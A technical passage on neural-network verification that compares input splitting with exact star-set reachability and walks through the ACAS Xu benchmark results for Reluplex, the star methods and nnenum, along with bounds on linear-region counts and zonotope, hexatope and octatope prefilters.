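One might hope that cutting the square first would also help the exact method. It can't improve the result, because the exact method already returns the true reachable set. It also increases the number of stars. Each of the 2n boxes with an unstable neuron splits in two, and the others remain whole, so the total is

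(n² − 2n) + 2·2n = n² + 2n.

That makes 8 stars for four boxes and 24 for sixteen, compared with 4 for the uncut square. With n = 2, the grid lines cut each of the four triangular linear regions in half. In any ReLU network, a box boundary can divide a linear region but can't merge two, so cutting the input never reduces the number of pieces. It also splits the sets of unsafe inputs into more fragments, which together cover the same points.

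Boxes that no kink crosses take little computation to analyze. For example, *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) describes an exact algorithm for two-dimensional pieces that splits a piece only where a coordinate changes sign. If no piece needs splitting, the running time grows only with the number of pieces times the number of their vertices, but in the worst case it is exponential.

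A grid can still help before an exact analysis because it creates independent jobs. Without one, the exact method starts with a single star and can use more processors only after unstable neurons have split that star. With 16 boxes, 16 processors can start immediately.

The speed-up is often less than the number of processors, because some boxes take much longer than others. When ReluVal checked boxes in parallel, a few slow threads often kept working while most of the others were idle. To reduce this imbalance, it uses a scheduling algorithm that finds the parts of the search likely to need the most splitting and redistributes them.

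The linear programs are smaller too. On the uncut square, each final star of the exact method has six inequalities, four from the box and one from each of the two neurons. After the grid cut, a star has four or five. The saving is trivial here, but if a network has 300 unstable neurons on the full input set and only 30 on each box, a final star carries at most 30 extra inequalities instead of up to 300. An implementation that finishes one box before starting the next may also need to hold fewer stars in memory at a time.

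### One cut, in different places

If we can afford only one cut, the obvious choice is to halve an input. Cutting x₁ at 0 gives two rectangles. On the right one, z₁ and z₂ both range from −1 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and each triangle has the upper side r ≤ 2(z + 1)/3. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, adding the two gives

y ≤ 4(x₁ + 1)/3 ≤ 8/3.

The left rectangle has a bound of 4/3, so the result for the whole square is 8/3, or about 2.67. Cutting x₂ at 0 also gives 8/3. Either cut gives a tighter bound than a neuron split at z₁ alone, which left the bound at 3.

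Cutting x₁ away from the middle gives a much tighter bound. With the cut at 0.6, both neurons range from −0.4 to 2 on the right rectangle, and the bound there is 7/3. On the left rectangle they range from −2 to 1.6, and the bound is about 2.31. Together the two rectangles give y ≤ 2.34, while the four equal quadrants give only y ≤ 2.5. Moving the cut in x₂ doesn't help, since any position other than 0 gives a bound above 8/3.

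A common rule is to halve the widest input. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that this takes little computation but ignores how the network depends on each input. In this square, x₁ and x₂ are equally wide, so the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) argues that a good rule should take account of the unstable neurons, because their relaxations cause the error. Finding the best cuts is hard even for neuron splits. Anderson and colleagues (2021) prove that it is NP-hard to choose the first-layer neurons whose splits reduce the error most, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

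### Where a uniform grid wastes its boxes

In the 100-box proof of y ≤ 2.1, 80 boxes have no unstable neuron. The network is linear on each of them, so cutting them smaller would change nothing. Of the other 20, only the two at the right-hand corners have a bound above 2. In the other 18, the output is too far below the threshold for the error to matter.

Splitting only the boxes that fail avoids most of this work. The procedure starts with the four quadrants and, in each round, cuts every box whose bound exceeds 2.1 into four equal parts. Only the two corner boxes fail each time, so each round adds six boxes. After three rounds, the corner boxes have side 1/8 and a bound of 2.0625, and the proof is complete with 22 boxes.

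The same reasoning applies to other kinds of error. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) analyzes a network that chooses among a few actions, and its method adds error only in cells where more than one action is possible. It shows two partitions with the same number of cells, one of which has less error because its cells with multiple actions cover a smaller area. Its algorithm therefore splits a cell only if it contains more than one action. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) analyzes a car that has to climb a hill, and refines a mostly uniform grid in a few key areas. The final grid still has 341,523 cells, so selective cutting doesn't guarantee a small number.

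The share of boxes in a uniform grid on which the network is linear depends on the number of neurons. Each first-layer neuron has its kink along a straight line, which crosses at most 2n − 1 boxes of an n × n grid, so 50 such neurons can put kinks in every box of a 10 × 10 grid. With n = 1,000, the same 50 lines cross fewer than a tenth of the million boxes. For a larger network, a coarse grid may therefore have no linear boxes on which to save work, and most of the possible savings then come from boxes whose outputs are far from the limit.

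Everett and colleagues tested this kind of saving on a random network with two inputs and 50 hidden neurons. An existing method ran the network on sample inputs and stopped splitting any box whose computed outputs lay within the range of the sample outputs. Their version did the same, but always split next the box whose computed outputs extended furthest beyond that range. After two seconds it had used 280 boxes, and the area of its computed output set was 1.8 percent larger than the true one. With the same two seconds and the same way of bounding each box, the existing method had an error almost five times as large.

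## Exact star analysis of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

In the two-neuron network, the exact star method reached its worst case of four stars. With 300 neurons, the worst case is more stars than any computer could store, so the method is useful only if real networks produce far fewer. Tran and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on the ACAS Xu networks, 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

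### The networks and four of their properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether to turn. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which need less than 3 megabytes in total.

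Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder. Every network takes five of them as inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The remaining two are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network. N2_8, for example, is the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a remaining time of 80 seconds.

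Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear-of-conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues defined ten properties that the networks should have. Properties φ1 to φ4 apply to most of the networks, and each of the others applies to only one. The table gives the results of Reluplex, the verifier their paper introduces.

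| Property | Encounter | Requirement | Result of Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | The intruder is far away and much slower | The clear-of-conflict score is at most 1500 | Holds on 41 networks, no answer in time on 4 |
| φ2 | The same | Clear-of-conflict never has the highest (worst) score | Holds on 1 network, fails on 35 |
| φ3 | The intruder is straight ahead and approaching | Clear-of-conflict never has the lowest score | Holds on all 42 networks tested |
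| φ4 | The intruder is straight ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the own aircraft | Clear-of-conflict never has the lowest score | Holds on all 42 networks tested |

The failures of φ2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and searches for an input that violates the property. It allows a neuron's output to differ from the ReLU of its input and repairs these differences one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. For φ3, it made an average of about 1,240 splits per network. It never computes the reachable set, so a new question about the same inputs requires a new search.

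### Seventeen proofs on 90 cores

The 45 networks and four properties make 180 combinations, and the 2019 experiment covers 17 of them: one for φ1, five for φ2 and eleven for φ3. Its results table lists all 17 as safe, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly the methods find violations. The machine was a rented Amazon server with 96 cores. The exact star method used 90 of them, whereas Reluplex can't use more than one. Adding up the 17 rows gives these totals:

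| Method | Cores | Proved safe, out of 17 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 4.2 hours |
| Exact star method | 90 | 17 | 33 minutes |
| Approx-star | 1 | 14 | 109 seconds |
| DeepPoly-style bounds | 1 | 6 | 100 seconds |
| Zonotopes | 1 | 5 | 1.2 seconds |

Tran and colleagues report that the exact method was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex. This is the mean of the 17 individual ratios. The ratio of the total times is only about 8, because φ1 on network N1_1 took three quarters of the exact method's time, and the method was only four times faster there.

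Most of the exact method's speed advantage over Reluplex comes from the extra cores. For φ3 on N2_8, the exact method took 790 seconds on a single core, while Reluplex took 653 seconds. With ten cores, the exact method took 80 seconds, almost a tenfold speedup, but with 90 cores it still took 31 seconds. The analysis of this network ends with 421 stars and has fewer in the earlier layers, so there are probably too few stars to keep 90 cores busy.

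The comparison with ordinary polyhedra is fairer because both methods ran on 90 cores. The polyhedron method exceeded its one-hour limit on seven of the 17 instances, and the star method was between 36 and 80 times faster on the other ten. This fits the earlier explanation that affine maps are the slow step for polyhedra.

Of the approximate methods, approx-star proved more than twice as many instances as either the zonotope method or DeepPoly. Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of those two methods for this test, so the results don't necessarily carry over to the original tools. Their DeepPoly version solves linear programs to bound each neuron, as approx-star does, which explains why the two took about the same time. The zonotope method solves no linear programs and never took much more than a tenth of a second.

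The five φ2 rows list φ2 as holding on N2_1, N2_2, N2_3 and N5_1, but Katz and colleagues tested φ2 on 36 networks, including these four, and found that it holds on only one. If both papers define φ2 the same way, at least three of these rows are wrong. The results table gives one verdict for both Reluplex and the exact star method, so a difference in how the two papers define φ2 seems more likely than an error in the star program. Without the φ2 rows, approx-star proves all 12 remaining instances, the DeepPoly-style bounds prove 6 and zonotopes prove 5, and the exact method's average advantage over Reluplex drops from 19 to about 15.

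### Sixty stars that contain every counterexample

Because φ3 holds on N2_8, the network's reachable set for φ3's inputs contains no violations to examine. Tran and colleagues therefore made up a stricter property for the same inputs, under which an output is unsafe if the clear-of-conflict score is at least 15.8 and the strong-right score is at most 15.09. They could reuse the 421 stars from the proof of φ3 because the reachable set depends on the inputs and not on the property.

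As with the two-neuron network, the program added the two inequalities that define the unsafe outputs to the predicate of every star. The extended predicate had no solution for 361 of the stars and had solutions for the other 60. Each of these 60 predicates, combined with the centre and basis vectors of the input star, defines a polytope inside the input box. The union of the 60 polytopes is the complete set of counterexamples, which took about one second to build.

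The 60 polytopes contain every unsafe input and no safe ones. Any unsafe input has some activation pattern, so it satisfies the predicate of the star for that pattern. Because the star gives the input's true scores, the input also satisfies the two added inequalities and lies in one of the polytopes. Conversely, every point of a polytope is an input whose true scores are unsafe. This converse argument fails for approx-star because its triangles allow outputs that the network never produces, so its predicate can also admit safe inputs.

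Sixty of the 421 stars is 14 percent, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of unsafe inputs, because the pieces of the input box can differ greatly in size. Finding that share would require computing the volumes of the polytopes.

Random simulation can often find a single counterexample faster than exact star analysis, but the complete set of counterexamples shows the boundaries of the regions where the network fails. Tran and colleagues suggest using this set as a source of training examples to make the network more robust.

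### Why the count stays far below 2^300

The limit of 2^300 could be reached only if every neuron could be on or off independently of the others, which is geometrically impossible with only five inputs.

In the first layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension less than the input space. Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions into which n hyperplanes can cut a space of d dimensions. When we add the last hyperplane, it cuts in two every region that it passes through. The other n − 1 hyperplanes divide the new one, which has d − 1 dimensions, into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece lies in a different region. Therefore

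R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1),

where R(0, d) and R(n, 0) are both 1. The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients,

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

For three lines in a plane, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, the number of stars we found after adding a third neuron to the two-neuron network. For 50 neurons and five inputs, it gives 2,369,936, compared with 2^50, which is about 10^15. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) takes the formula from a 1975 result by Zaslavsky and notes that hyperplanes reach the limit when they are in general position, meaning that small shifts don't change the number of regions.

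The bound extends to deep networks one layer at a time, an approach whose history the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) traces. Inside a region of the first layer, the values that enter the second layer are affine functions of the five inputs. The second layer's 50 neurons therefore cut this region with at most 50 hyperplanes, into at most 2,369,936 parts. The same holds for every later layer, so a network with six such layers has at most

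2,369,936^6 ≈ 1.8 × 10^38

regions. This is smaller than 2^300 by a factor of about 10^52, though still hopelessly large.

Serra and colleagues prove a tighter bound by accounting for neurons that are off. If only two neurons in a layer are on in some region, the layer's output varies in at most two dimensions there, so the next layer's 50 neurons can cut the region into at most 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 parts. When all layers have the same width, this correction lowers the bound only if that width is less than twice the number of network inputs. With 50 neurons per layer and five inputs, the tighter formula gives the same 1.8 × 10^38.

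Counting only the unstable neurons makes a larger difference. As *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) points out, a neuron that is always on or always off within a region does not split that region. If at most ten neurons per layer were unstable in any region, the limit would be 638^6, or about 7 × 10^16. With at most three, it would be 8^6, or 262,144. The 421 stars of N2_8 correspond to average growth by a factor of 2.7 per layer, while two unstable neurons in a layer could produce a factor of up to 4.

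All these limits allow for the worst possible weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, consider random weights instead. For a network with N neurons, d inputs and one output, where N is at least d, they prove that the expected number of regions that meet a sufficiently large cube is at most

volume of the cube × (TN)^d / d!.

The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' values change with the input and on how tightly their offsets cluster. The formula doesn't include the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick also give a rough argument that the average over the whole input space should be at most about N^d/d!, which for 300 neurons and five inputs is 2 × 10^10.

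They argue that a deep network can exceed this number only if a typical neuron switches on and off many times across the input space. This would require very steep functions or finely coordinated weights, and ordinary training seems to produce neither. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The count began near N²/2, the value of the formula for d = 2, and changed little over 20 passes through the training data. A particular trained network could still have many regions, because T could grow during training, but these results make a few hundred stars on a small box less surprising.

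### How the count grows with the input box

Enlarging an input box can't reduce the number of a network's regions in it, since every region that meets the smaller box also meets the larger one. For a single layer in general position, the number of regions in a box is 1, plus the number of hyperplanes that cross the box, plus the number of pairs that intersect inside it, and so on up to groups of d hyperplanes.

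In the two-neuron network with the added neuron, three lines cross the input square and intersect at three points inside it, dividing it into seven regions. If both inputs range only from −0.4 to 0.4, the line x₁ = 1/2 no longer crosses the square. That leaves two lines and one intersection, which give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions.

If the hyperplanes are spread evenly, doubling the length of every side of the box makes about twice as many hyperplanes cross it and about four times as many pairs intersect inside it. With five inputs, about 32 times as many sets of five hyperplanes meet inside it. The count therefore grows slowly while the box is small and roughly in proportion to its volume once it is large, as in Hanin and Rolnick's formula.

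The worst-case number of stars doesn't depend on the size of the input box. According to *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020), one can always shift and shrink an arrangement of hyperplanes until all its regions meet a given bounded set. A small box gives few stars only if few of the boundaries between the network's linear regions pass through it.

The ACAS Xu results roughly follow this pattern. For φ1, the intruder can be in any direction with any heading, while for φ3 both angles are confined to a narrow range. The input box for φ1 has about 8,000 times the volume of the box for φ3. The exact method took 1,481 seconds for φ1 on N1_1 and an average of 25 seconds for the φ3 instances, so φ1 took about 60 times as long. This comparison is only rough because the networks differ.

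In *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Tran, Musau and colleagues used an exact method based on polyhedra, the predecessor of the star method, which produced 188 sets for φ3 on N2_9 and 16 for φ4. The box for φ4 fixes the intruder's heading at one value, so only four inputs vary, and the maximum number of regions one layer can create drops from 2,369,936 to 251,176. (The set counts may be lower than the number of activation patterns, because when a split produced one polyhedron inside the other, the program deleted the inner one.) But the same box for φ4 gave 295 sets on N3_8, about 18 times as many as on N2_9, so the position of a network's kinks can matter as much as the size of the box.

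## Making each split cheaper: the nnenum experiments

The running time of an exact star analysis is the number of stars times the average time per star. The network and its input set determine the number of stars, but the time per star depends on the program. Bak and colleagues built a tool, nnenum, that reduces the time per star through a series of changes to the exact method. On φ9, one of the ACAS Xu properties that apply to a single network, NNV and nnenum both enumerated 338,600 stars, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88.

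The nnenum experiments tested each change on all 45 networks and properties φ1 to φ4, giving 180 instances, each with a ten-minute limit on a six-core laptop. The property holds in 135 instances and fails in 45, of which 39 concern φ2. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The two right-hand columns give the time in seconds to prove φ1 and φ3 on network N1_1. The input box for φ1 is much larger than the one for φ3.

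| Change | Solved, out of 180 | φ1 on N1_1 | φ3 on N1_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | over 600 | 561 |
| Depth-first search | 124 | over 600 | 526 |
| Bounds instead of copies | 131 | 399 | 232 |
| Stored sample point | 147 | 166 | 116 |
| Zonotope around each star | 147 | 159 | 80 |
| Bounds for the whole layer first | 152 | 129 | 58 |
| Shrinking the zonotope's box | 166 | 50 | 58 |
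| 12 threads instead of one | 180 | 10 | 12 |

### Depth before breadth

An exact analysis keeps a list of stars that have not yet reached the output. At each step, the program takes one star from the list, passes it through one neuron, and puts one or two stars back. Breadth-first search takes the star that has advanced least, so the stars move through the network together, layer by layer. The 2019 star method worked in roughly this order. Depth-first search takes the star that has advanced furthest, follows it to the output, and checks it against the unsafe set before taking another.

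The search order hardly matters on a safe instance, because the program has to check every star anyway. On an unsafe instance, the program can stop at the first star that meets the unsafe set, and depth-first search often reaches such a star early. All 34 instances that only depth-first search solved are violations of φ2. Depth-first search also found a violation of φ3 on N1_7 in 0.7 seconds, while breadth-first search took 8 seconds.

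Depth-first search also needs less memory than breadth-first search, which may have to store all the stars of a layer at once. At each split, the program stores one star while it processes the other, so it never stores more than one star per neuron, or 300 for an ACAS Xu network.

### One linear program instead of two

Before splitting a star, the program must check whether the neuron is unstable. The first version of nnenum made two copies of the star, added z ≤ 0 to one and z ≥ 0 to the other, and solved an LP for each to check whether it was empty. Switching to computing the minimum and maximum of z, which also takes two LPs but no copies, roughly halved the running time. In the lecture slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) identifies unnecessary copying as the first bottleneck and LPs as the next.

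The program only needs to know the possible signs of z, not its exact minimum and maximum. It gets one possible sign from a sample point, a point of the star that it stores and passes through the network along with the star. If z is positive at the sample point, the program only has to compute the minimum, which takes one LP. If the minimum is zero or more, the neuron is always on, and if it is negative, the neuron is unstable. After a split, the sample point stays with the part that contains it, and the point where the LP found the minimum becomes the sample point of the other part.

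In the two-neuron network with the sample point (0.5, 0.2), the analysis needs four LPs to find the signs instead of six. At that point z₁ is 0.7, so the program solves only one LP, which finds the minimum, −2, at (−1, −1). It then splits the star and uses (−1, −1) as the sample point for the negative part. The positive part keeps the old sample point, where z₂ is 0.3, so one LP is again enough. In the negative part, z₂ is 0 at the new sample point, which rules out neither sign, so the program has to solve both LPs.

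### A zonotope around each star

Most neurons are stable on most stars, so solving an LP to confirm this each time is wasteful. nnenum therefore stores a zonotope with every star that contains the star. Both sets go through the same affine maps, and when a neuron is off, the program sets the same row to zero in both. At a split, the star gains an inequality and the zonotope stays as it was. The zonotope still contains the star, because the new inequality can only make the star smaller.

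A simple sum gives the range of z over a zonotope. If this range lies entirely on one side of zero, so does the star's, which means the neuron is stable and the program can skip the LP. If the range contains zero, the program goes back to the sample point and an LP. Bak and colleagues call the zonotope check a prefilter. The result stays exact because an LP still decides every case the prefilter can't.

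Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024) reported in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* that finding the neurons' bounds for φ3 on N1_6 took 91,762 LPs without a prefilter and 11,152 with a zonotope prefilter. However, the zonotope didn't increase the number of instances solved in the ten-minute test. It made easy instances faster but had little effect on hard ones, and φ1 on N4_4 slowed from 523 to 584 seconds. After many splits, a star may cover only a small part of the input box while its zonotope still covers the whole box, so the zonotope's ranges nearly always contain zero.

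The program can also save work by computing bounds earlier. Suppose the first ten neurons of a layer are unstable and the fiftieth is stable. If the program checks each neuron only when it reaches it, it may have to check the fiftieth neuron in up to 2^10 stars. If it checks the whole layer before the first split, one check is enough, because a neuron that is always on in a star is also always on in every part of that star. However, this adds work for the unstable neurons, because the program must compute their bounds again after each split. Overall, the number of solved instances rose slightly, from 147 to 152.

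### Shrinking the box

A zonotope becomes a better prefilter if its box shrinks after each split. The star and its zonotope have the same centre and basis vectors, so nnenum stores these only once. The star limits the coefficients α with its predicate, while the zonotope has a lower and an upper limit for each coefficient. The zonotope is valid as long as its box contains every α that satisfies the predicate.

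In the input square, α₁ runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and α₂ from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A split adds the inequality 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1. Its boundary runs from the middle of the bottom edge to the top left corner, and the star keeps the triangle to the left of this line. None of the triangle lies in the right half of the square, so we can move the right side of the box from α₁ = 1 to α₁ = 0. The new box is half the size of the old one, though still larger than the triangle. If a later neuron computes z = α₁ − 1/2, z ranges from −1.5 to 0.5 over the old box but only from −1.5 to −0.5 over the new one, so we know the neuron is always off without solving an LP.

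Finding the new side doesn't take an LP either. For an inequality f·α ≤ g, the program picks the corner v of the box where f·v is smallest. The slack at this corner is

s = g − f·v.

If s is negative, no point of the box satisfies the inequality, and this part of the split is empty. Otherwise, moving away from v along coordinate i uses up |fᵢ| of the slack per unit of distance, so the box only has to extend s/|fᵢ| from v in that direction. In the example, v is (−1, −1), f·v is −3 and s is 2. The box has to extend 2/2 = 1 to the right and 2/1 = 2 upwards. It was 2 wide and 2 high, so only the right side moves.

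This calculation uses one inequality at a time, so it can miss bounds that follow only from several inequalities together. In the two-neuron network, the star with both neurons off is the left triangle, with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its two cuts run along the diagonals of the square. Either cut alone leaves a triangle that touches all four sides of the square, so the box doesn't shrink, although the two cuts together imply α₁ ≤ 0.

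Bak and colleagues also tried a more thorough version, which solves LPs to find the range of each coefficient over the whole predicate. It gives the smallest possible box but requires solving two LPs per coefficient after each split, or ten for an ACAS Xu network. This version solved 157 instances, compared with 166 for the simple one. On φ3 for N1_1, it took 103 seconds, compared with 58 when the box didn't shrink. Bak and colleagues expect its disadvantage to grow with the number of inputs.

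### Twelve threads

nnenum solved the 14 remaining instances, all of which concerned φ1, by using 12 threads. Each thread processes its own list of stars. When a thread runs out of stars, the other threads transfer some of theirs to it through a shared queue.

The 180 instances took about 88 minutes in total, and the φ1 instances account for almost nine tenths of that. The hardest, φ1 on N4_6, took 408 seconds. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that nnenum can verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop, which is true of each instance separately but not of all 180 together.

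On long safe instances, the 12 threads were about five times as fast as one, which is reasonable for six physical cores. On unsafe instances, the effect depended on where the violations were. The time for φ2 fell from 94 seconds to 2 on N2_9, presumably because one thread happened to start close to a violation, but rose from 2 seconds to 5 on N3_6.

Another test used φ2 on N4_2, where every tool in an earlier comparison had run out of memory or exceeded the 55-minute limit. A single thread enumerated the 484,555 stars in 655 seconds, or about 1.4 milliseconds per star. A rented server with 48 physical cores took about 15 seconds. There were enough stars to keep every core busy, unlike in the 2019 test on N2_8, which ended with only 421.

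All these measurements come from ACAS Xu networks. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their changes to this benchmark, though they consider the networks similar to others used for control.

### Approx-star on the same instances

Approx-star had proved 14 of the 17 instances in the 2019 experiment. Bak and colleagues ran it on all 180 instances, and it proved only 68. The exact method also proved these 68 quickly. The largest difference in time was on φ3 for N3_3, where exact enumeration took 3.1 seconds and approx-star took 1.2. Antal and colleagues, who wrote a separate implementation of both star methods, also found that over-approximation verified only some of the ACAS Xu networks.

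The lower success rate is partly due to the 45 unsafe instances, which no sound method can prove safe, whereas the 2019 table listed all 17 of its instances as safe. Without the unsafe instances, approx-star still proved only 68 of 135, about half.

The 2019 selection was also favourable. It contained eleven instances of φ3, and approx-star proved them all. When Tran and colleagues later ran approx-star for φ3 on all 45 networks, it proved 29 of the 42 where the property holds. For φ4 it proved 32 of 42.

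These two results total 61 proofs. If approx-star proved the same 61 instances in the test by Bak and colleagues, only seven of its 68 proofs there concerned φ1 or φ2, although 51 instances of those properties are safe. The two properties share an input box far larger than the one for φ3. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), on another exact method, attributes its slow results on φ1 to the many linear regions in this box. Approx-star also becomes less accurate as the box grows. Half of the 180 instances use the large φ1 and φ2 box, compared with six of the 17.

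The new results cast further doubt on the φ2 rows of the 2019 table. Bak and colleagues list φ2 as violated on N2_1, N2_2, N2_3 and N5_1, but that table lists all four networks as safe.

### Approximating first

Reducing the computation per star does not reduce the number of stars. For φ7, whose input set is the network's entire input space, nnenum enumerated hundreds of millions of stars over 5,948 seconds before it found a violation. Hanin and Rolnick's rough estimate for a network of this size was 2 × 10^10 regions, so a proof of safety might have taken many times longer.

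Exact enumeration also takes about the same time however far the outputs are from the unsafe set. Property φ1 requires a score of at most 1500, and on N1_1 the score is always below 1. A very loose over-approximation would prove φ1, but the exact method still enumerates every star. It took 50 seconds for φ1 on this network and 46 seconds for φ2, a much stricter property with the same input box.

Bak's slides therefore suggest choosing at each unstable neuron whether to split the star or add a triangle, since neither is always best. Bak (2021) describes a version of *nnenum* that approximates first and splits a star at an unstable neuron only if the result is inconclusive. This is branch and bound on the signs of the neurons' inputs. Once a part of the star passes, it needs no further splits, however many unstable neurons it still has.

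The two-neuron network shows when this helps. To prove y ≤ 3.5, one approximate run is enough, because approx-star gives an upper bound of 3. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the first run fails, and the program splits at z₁. The negative part has a bound of 2 and passes. The positive part still has a bound of 3 and fails, so the program splits it at z₂, after which both pieces are exact and pass. The program ends with three stars instead of four, but it ran three approximate analyses, two of which failed, to avoid one split.

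In a large network, failed attempts can take more time than the successful ones save. An exact analysis that ends with M stars has made M − 1 splits, so a program that tries an approximation before every split may run M − 1 approximate analyses that fail. For φ2 on N4_2, that would be 484,554 attempts. Bak reports that applying this classic refinement strategy directly to neural networks slows the analysis, because the approximation errors cascade through the layers. A split near the input removes one triangle, but the error from the remaining triangles may still be too large at the output.

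The approximate runs thus have to be fast and reasonably accurate. According to the tool's entry in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), nnenum combines three types of zonotopes with triangle stars. A failed attempt with a zonotope takes little time because it needs no LPs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a version that adds bounds similar to DeepPoly's, with one lower and one upper inequality per neuron. That version can also use Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, instead of the free solver GLPK.

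The first of these competitions, in 2020, included 186 ACAS Xu instances, and results were submitted for six tools. Bak reports that nnenum outperformed all the others on these instances, sometimes by orders of magnitude. It was the only tool to solve every instance, and it took less than ten seconds for each.

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, used the same techniques to check whether two networks, such as an original and its compressed version, give nearly the same outputs. They send a star through the first network and use the predicate of each resulting star to restrict the input star for the second network. The two output stars then share their coefficients, so subtracting one star's centre and basis matrix from the other's gives the exact difference between the networks' outputs.

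Even with the zonotope prefilter, their exact version took 54,390 seconds for nine instances, and they later approximated some of the splits. They also found that LP solvers become unreliable when the two networks have almost the same weights, because corresponding neurons then cut the star along almost the same surface and leave extremely thin pieces. They therefore use exact rational arithmetic to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it.

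### Hexatopes and octatopes

A prefilter can rule out more splits if it uses a set that fits the star more closely than a zonotope does. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues tested two such sets. Both are stars with restricted predicates. In a hexatope, each inequality limits the difference between two coefficients, αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b, or a single coefficient. An octatope also allows limits on sums, so its inequalities have the form ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ b. Every hexatope is therefore an octatope. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

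In the two-neuron network, all the cuts run along diagonals, so an octatope can represent each of the four triangles exactly. The cut 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1 has a different slope, so an octatope can only enclose the resulting star. The triangle that remains after this cut has an area of 1, and the smallest box around it has an area of 2. An octatope can add the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, which removes the top right corner of the box and reduces the area to 1.5. A hexatope does no better than the box, because any limit on α₁ − α₂ that removes part of the box also removes part of the triangle.

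These restrictions make it possible to replace the general LP with a minimum-cost flow problem, the task of sending goods through a network of pipes as cheaply as possible. For a hexatope, each coefficient becomes a junction and each inequality αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b becomes a pipe from j to i with a cost of b per unit. The weights of the function to be maximised become the amounts that the junctions need. For an octatope, one first replaces each coefficient αᵢ with (αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻)/2. A limit on a sum, αᵢ + αⱼ ≤ b, then turns into two limits on differences,

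αᵢ⁺ − αⱼ⁻ ≤ b and αⱼ⁺ − αᵢ⁻ ≤ b,

at the price of twice as many variables. Some flow algorithms take a number of steps that depends only on the numbers of junctions and pipes, and not on the size of the costs. No such algorithm is known for general LPs.

The table gives the number of LPs for φ3 on N1_6. The last three rows use LPs to tighten the set after each split.

| Prefilter | LPs for neuron bounds | LPs for tightening | Total |
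|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, never tightened | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

A perfect prefilter would still leave 1,886 of the LPs for neuron bounds, because in those cases the neuron is unstable. The octatope comes closer to this minimum than the zonotope, saving 811 LPs. But tightening the octatope takes over 100,000 additional LPs, so the total is higher than with no prefilter. The number of possible inequalities grows with the square of the number of coefficients, of which ACAS Xu has only five.

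The flow algorithm was also slower in practice. For φ4 on N2_7, the analysis optimised over octatopes 38,748 times. Gurobi, solving each problem as an ordinary LP, averaged 0.17 milliseconds per call, or about 7 seconds in total. A flow solver from a Python library averaged 1.9 milliseconds, or about 74 seconds in total, and failed on 0.65 percent of the calls. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues note that existing flow solvers are less well optimised than LP solvers, and think they are likely to be easier to improve.

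## Cutting the input box instead of the neurons

Even in nnenum, exact analysis has to process every star. Input splitting instead quickly computes a loose bound on a whole box and cuts the box only when that bound fails to prove the property. ReluVal, the interval-based verifier, was built on this idea.

### ReluVal's loop

For every neuron, ReluVal keeps a symbolic interval, which is a pair of linear functions of the network's inputs, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, the distance x to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 20.

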